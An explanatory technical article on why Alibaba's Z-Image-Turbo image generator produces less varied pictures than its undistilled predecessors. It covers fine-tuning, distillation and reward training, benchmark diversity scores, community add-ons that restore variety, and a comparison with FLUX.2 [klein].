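Alibaba's Z-Image family has models from three stages of one training process, and the developers rate each later model lower for diversity. The models share a transformer architecture and have 6 billion parameters each, so neither architecture nor size can explain the differences between them.

The developers, Tongyi-MAI, released the fast Z-Image-Turbo on 26 November 2025 and the slower Z-Image on 27 January 2026. The ratings below come from their GitHub page, *Z-Image*.

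| Model | Training | Steps | Guidance | Visual quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Omni-Base | Pretraining only | 50 | Yes | Medium | High |
| Z-Image | Also fine-tuning on selected images | 50 | Yes | High | Medium |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Also distillation and reward training | 8 | No | Very high | Low |

The page does not explain how the team arrived at these ratings. The model card for the slower model, Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image*, compares it only with Turbo, rating Z-Image's diversity "High" and Turbo's "Low". The card claims that Z-Image varies more between seeds in composition, faces and lighting. Z-Image's rating may have changed from "Medium" to "High" only because the card leaves out Omni-Base.

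Omni-Base had not been released when Z-Image came out. ModelScope, a site for sharing open models, announced that Omni-Base would follow. Until it is released, outside researchers can test the training step from Z-Image to Turbo but not the one from Omni-Base to Z-Image.

### Pretraining on many kinds of pictures and captions

The technical report *Z-Image* (2025) describes the training. Pretraining used real pictures. Automatic filters removed pictures that were blurred, watermarked, heavily compressed or identified by a classifier as AI-generated. The team also removed near-duplicates and built a large map of concepts, partly from Wikipedia, to find subjects with too few pictures and sample them more often.

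A captioning model wrote long, medium and short captions for the pictures, as well as lists of tags and imitations of user prompts. Most of the imitations mention only part of the picture. Training also occasionally used the original web text. Mixing caption lengths reduced the loss of variety in the experiment by Brack and colleagues, so this mixture may have contributed to Omni-Base's high rating.

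### How fine-tuning on selected images narrows a model

After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the model mainly on carefully selected pictures with very detailed captions. *Z-Image* calls this "Distribution Narrowing" and describes it as a move "from a diversity-maximizing regime to a quality-maximizing operating point". The stated aim was to stop the model producing low-quality kinds of picture, such as those with unstable styles, and to give its output a consistent look.

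Selection changes how often each kind of picture appears in the training data. If p(x) is the share of pictures of kind x before selection, and a(x) is the fraction of them that the developers keep, then afterwards

p_selected(x) ∝ p(x) · a(x)

The four compositions in the guidance example have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the developers keep 8% of the first kind, 4% of the second, 2% of the third and 1% of the fourth, the shares in the selected set become 65%, 25%, 8% and 2%, and the effective number of compositions falls from 3.6 to 2.5. This can happen even if no one dislikes the fourth composition, which may just be harder to photograph well. Guidance would then magnify these differences in share.

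The formula resembles the one for the optimum of reward training, with the developers' selection in place of the reward. But fine-tuning normally uses the same denoising loss as pretraining, which penalises a model for neglecting any kind of picture in the selected set. Fine-tuning should therefore narrow the model's output only to the range of the selected pictures, whereas reward training can continue until one kind is left.

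The team tried to limit the damage by balancing concepts during fine-tuning, sampling rare subjects and styles more often and common ones less often. This protects the range of things the model can draw, but it doesn't guarantee variety among images made from the same prompt. For example, a balanced training set could contain as many huskies as beagles and still show every dog in a studio portrait.

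The team also fine-tuned several copies of the model, each for a different strength such as realism or following instructions, and averaged their weights. The technical report presents this as a way to cancel out each copy's biases, but includes no test of its effect on variety.

Comparing Omni-Base with Z-Image would not isolate the effect of selecting pictures, because the prompts changed too. During fine-tuning, a language model called the prompt enhancer expanded them, so that Z-Image would work well with it later. A user who types "a dog" without the enhancer gives Z-Image a prompt unlike most of those it was fine-tuned on. In the experiment by Brack and colleagues, long captions alone reduced variety for short prompts.

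### Distillation driven by guidance

Z-Image needs about 100 network runs per picture, because guidance requires two runs in each of 50 steps. Turbo needs eight. The team distilled Turbo with a form of distribution matching, which, as in SDXL, penalizes the student only slightly if it stops producing some kind of picture.

Their version, Decoupled DMD, separates two things that ordinary distribution matching distillation combines. The teacher's score normally includes guidance, so the update can be written as

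s_guided − s_student = [s(x|c) − s_student] + (w − 1) · [s(x|c) − s(x|∅)]

where s(x|c) and s(x|∅) are the teacher's scores with and without the prompt, and w is the guidance scale. The first bracket is distribution matching proper. The second is what the team calls CFG augmentation, after classifier-free guidance. They found that this second part does most of the work of turning a slow model into a fast one, while distribution matching keeps training stable and removes faults. Decoupled DMD adds noise to the student's pictures on a separate schedule for each part.

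This finding may also be relevant to variety. The second bracket doesn't contain the student's score, so it doesn't weaken when the student already makes too many pictures of one kind, and only the first bracket can correct this excess. The team developed the method to fix blurred detail and shifted colours, and the technical report doesn't test whether the method makes pictures from different seeds more alike.

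Turbo's pictures show the effect of guidance even at the recommended guidance scale of zero. Training built that effect into the weights, so a user can't turn it off.

### Adding a reward during distillation

The team then combined distillation with reward training in a method called DMDR. In *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual order, distillation first and reward training afterwards, is risky. The penalty meant to keep the model close to the original then keeps it close to the distilled student, which is a poor reference because distillation "inherently loses some modes". DMDR keeps the slow teacher as the reference during reward training.

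The method has two stages. In the first, each picture's distillation update is multiplied by a weight

R(x) = exp(r(x) / r_max)

where r(x) is the picture's reward and r_max the highest reward in the current batch. If a front view of a dog scores 1.0 and a side view 0.8, their weights are 2.72 and 2.23, so the front view has 22% more influence on training. That is a mild preference. It also disappears if the student matches the teacher exactly, because the difference between their scores is then zero whatever the weight. The weights can favour high-scoring pictures only while the student falls short of its teacher.

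The second stage adds the reward directly:

L = L_DMD + λ · L_reward

Jiang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with HPS v2.1 as the reward. After 1,000 rounds of plain distillation, they continued training with distillation alone, reward alone, or both together. Reward alone gave the highest score on the training prompts, but the score on new prompts stopped improving and prompt following collapsed. Combining the two improved both the score on new prompts and prompt following over distillation alone.

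The experiment shows that the teacher's influence helps prevent reward hacking, but not that it preserves variety. A model could score well on both measures by producing the same good picture for a prompt whatever the seed. Distribution matching loses variety even without a reward, and for the same reason it protects only weakly against such repetition.

*Guiding Distribution Matching Distillation with Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes even the protection against reward hacking. It argues that DMDR simply sums two losses that can conflict, since matching the teacher doesn't account for what users prefer, and that this conflict can itself lead to reward hacking.

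After DMDR, the team trained Turbo with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of a better and a worse picture, to improve things a program can check, such as spelling and the number of objects. They then used GRPO with a reward for realism, attractiveness and following instructions. So Turbo also went through reward training after distillation, the order that Jiang and colleagues warn about. The technical report's description of the GRPO stage does not mention a penalty for moving away from the distilled model.

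### How much less varied Turbo is

The ratings have no stated metric, but the technical report also gives scores from *OneIG-Bench*, which measures variety among pictures made from the same prompt. The team used English and Chinese prompts.

| Model | Variety, English | Prompt following, English | Variety, Chinese | Prompt following, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.429 | 0.565 | – | – |
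| SDXL | 0.296 | 0.688 | – | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.238 | 0.786 | – | – |
| Qwen-Image | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.279 | 0.825 |
| Z-Image | 0.194 | 0.881 | 0.243 | 0.793 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.139 | 0.840 | 0.134 | 0.782 |

Turbo scored 28% lower than Z-Image on variety with English prompts and 45% lower with Chinese ones. It had the lowest variety of the 25 models in the English comparison and the 13 in the Chinese one. Turbo also followed prompts slightly less well than Z-Image, so fewer mistakes can't explain the drop in variety.

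The card rates the variety of Z-Image "High", and Z-Image is more varied than Turbo. But in the table, its variety score with English prompts was the seventh-lowest of the 25 models and less than half that of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of the difference from the early models therefore exists before distillation and reward training. Some of the difference comes from the early models' mistakes, and without access to Omni-Base, nobody outside the team can tell how much comes from fine-tuning.

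Turbo's pictures are less varied than Z-Image's, but they look better. On PRISM-Bench, where a vision-language model grades the pictures, Turbo scored 80.3 for aesthetics and Z-Image scored 76.2. Their scores for prompt following were almost equal. Turbo also ranked fourth, and first among open models, on Alibaba AI Arena in November 2025. Voters there see only one picture from each of two models, so they can't see that Turbo would give nearly the same picture with another seed.

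Turbo's small number of generation steps probably doesn't cause its low variety. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) reports *OneIG-Bench* scores for Turbo with its usual eight steps and with only two. The variety score was 13.85 out of 100 both times, while the text-rendering score fell from 99.3 to 92.9. If using fewer steps reduced variety, the two-step pictures should have been more alike than the eight-step ones.

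*z image turbo sda*, the hobbyist add-on, provides an independent comparison of Turbo and its teacher. With 16 seeds per prompt, the average LPIPS distance was 0.745 for a 50-step teacher and 0.564 for Turbo, so Turbo was 24% less varied. This agrees fairly well with the team's English result, though the two measures aren't on the same scale and the card doesn't give the number of prompts.

These comparisons can't show how much of the loss comes from distillation, built-in guidance or reward training, because Turbo differs from Z-Image in all three. Testing the model after each of Decoupled DMD, DMDR and the final reward training would separate their effects much better. The technical report shows sample pictures from these stages, but its *OneIG-Bench* tables include only the finished models.

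### Retraining Turbo to respond to the seed

The add-on in *z image turbo sda* is a small set of extra weights that makes Turbo respond to a change of noise more as its teacher does. During training, both models estimate the finished picture from two different noise arrays. The program blurs the estimates, so that only the broad composition counts, and compares the change from one array to the other:

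L = 1 − cos(Δ_teacher, Δ_student)

The first loss term is zero when the two changes point in the same direction, whatever their size. A second term keeps Turbo's pictures sharp by holding its predictions close to the original ones. The developer turned off the first term at the lowest noise level because changes there only blurred the picture.

This resembles the geometry-aware distillation of Huang and colleagues, but it uses two unrelated noise arrays instead of making a small change to one. An experiment by Tang and colleagues supports the general approach. They measured how far apart two seeds were after the first step in a distilled Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and compared that distance with the teacher's. Across the original student and seven repaired versions, variety rose from 0.213 to 0.290 as the average error in that distance, relative to the teacher, fell by a factor of 2.7.

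At its best, the add-on recovered 70% of the variety that Turbo had lost, but hands and limbs came out worse. The developer therefore released a version that recovers 58%, though it still sometimes gets anatomy wrong in complicated poses.

### Add-ons that disturb the prompt

Other users found a fix that needs no training. Soon after Turbo's release, several wrote add-ons for ComfyUI, a program in which users assemble the steps of image generation from blocks. One add-on, described on PromptHero's *SeedVarianceEnhancer (optimized for Z-Image Turbo)*, puts random noise into the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. Its author, who calls it a hack, admired Turbo but was frustrated by the model's low diversity.

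RamonGuthrie's *ComfyUI-RBG-SmartSeedVariance* offers the same kind of repair with seven presets, and lists both Qwen-Image and Turbo among the models that need it. *ComfyUi-ConditioningNoiseInjection*, a tool described by RunComfy, adds the noise during only part of the process.

Perturbing the text embedding gives each picture a slightly different prompt. Turbo responds weakly to the initial noise but strongly to text, so a small change to the prompt may alter the composition more than a new seed does. If the perturbation lasts only for the first steps, it works much like CADS (Sadat et al.), in effect delaying the full prompt until the layout has begun to form.

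The add-on can't distinguish the important parts of the prompt from the rest, so noise that changes the dog's pose might also change its breed, even when the prompt specifies one. RamonGuthrie promises to preserve the intention of the prompt, but SeedVarianceEnhancer's creator acknowledges on PromptHero that the noise changes how the model interprets it.

*TokenRepel* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what to expect from CADS on a distilled model. It applied CADS to the nine-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein], another distilled model, which makes a picture in four steps. The average DreamSim distance between pictures rose from 0.196 to 0.226, while the GenEval score for prompt following fell from 0.881 to 0.832. The gain in variety was modest, and the pictures still varied less than those from an unmodified FLUX.1-dev, which scored 0.256.

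The "Turbo Creativity" option in SourcePulse's *ComfyUI-ZImagePowerNodes* add-on scrambles the latent to vary the composition without changing the prompt. This might work for the same reason as Harrington and colleagues' adjusted noise, which gives the model starting points that ordinary seeds rarely provide.

### The same split in FLUX.2 [klein]

Black Forest Labs also promotes its undistilled models partly for their variety. The announcement of its fast models, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, describes two sizes, with four and nine billion parameters, each available as a distilled model and as an undistilled "Base" model. It says the Base models have "higher output diversity" and recommends them for research and fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the card for the smaller Base model, makes the same claim about diversity, but neither passage gives a figure.

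Measurements of the distilled model fit the company's description. Yu and colleagues made four pictures for each GenEval prompt with three unmodified models.

| Model | DreamSim distance | Vendi score (maximum 4) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.321 | 1.96 | 0.554 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.256 | 1.87 | 0.665 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, distilled | 0.196 | 1.68 | 0.881 |

The distilled klein was the least varied and by far the best at following prompts, so some of SDXL's extra variety probably consists of mistakes. The comparison also leaves out the Base model, so it can't show how much variety klein lost in distillation.

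Metzer and colleagues found that the Base model gave less varied pictures when they raised its guidance scale. Switching from the distilled klein to Base may therefore add little variety unless the user also keeps the guidance scale low, which the distilled model doesn't allow in the same way.

Yu and colleagues' method, TokenRepel, recovered more variety in the distilled klein than CADS did. It generates a set of pictures together and compares the features of their patches. When a patch in one picture closely resembles a patch in another, for example because both show a dog's paw, TokenRepel rotates the patch's features away from the match. It doesn't change unrelated patches, and it removes any part of the change that works against the prompt. In klein, it makes these changes only in the first of the four steps.

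The DreamSim distance rose to 0.264, slightly above FLUX.1-dev's, and the GenEval score fell to 0.853. Generation took about a third longer. In FLUX.1-dev, about 86% of patches had a close match in another picture at the first step, and about 10% did near the end, so most of the sameness the method can remove is there at the start.
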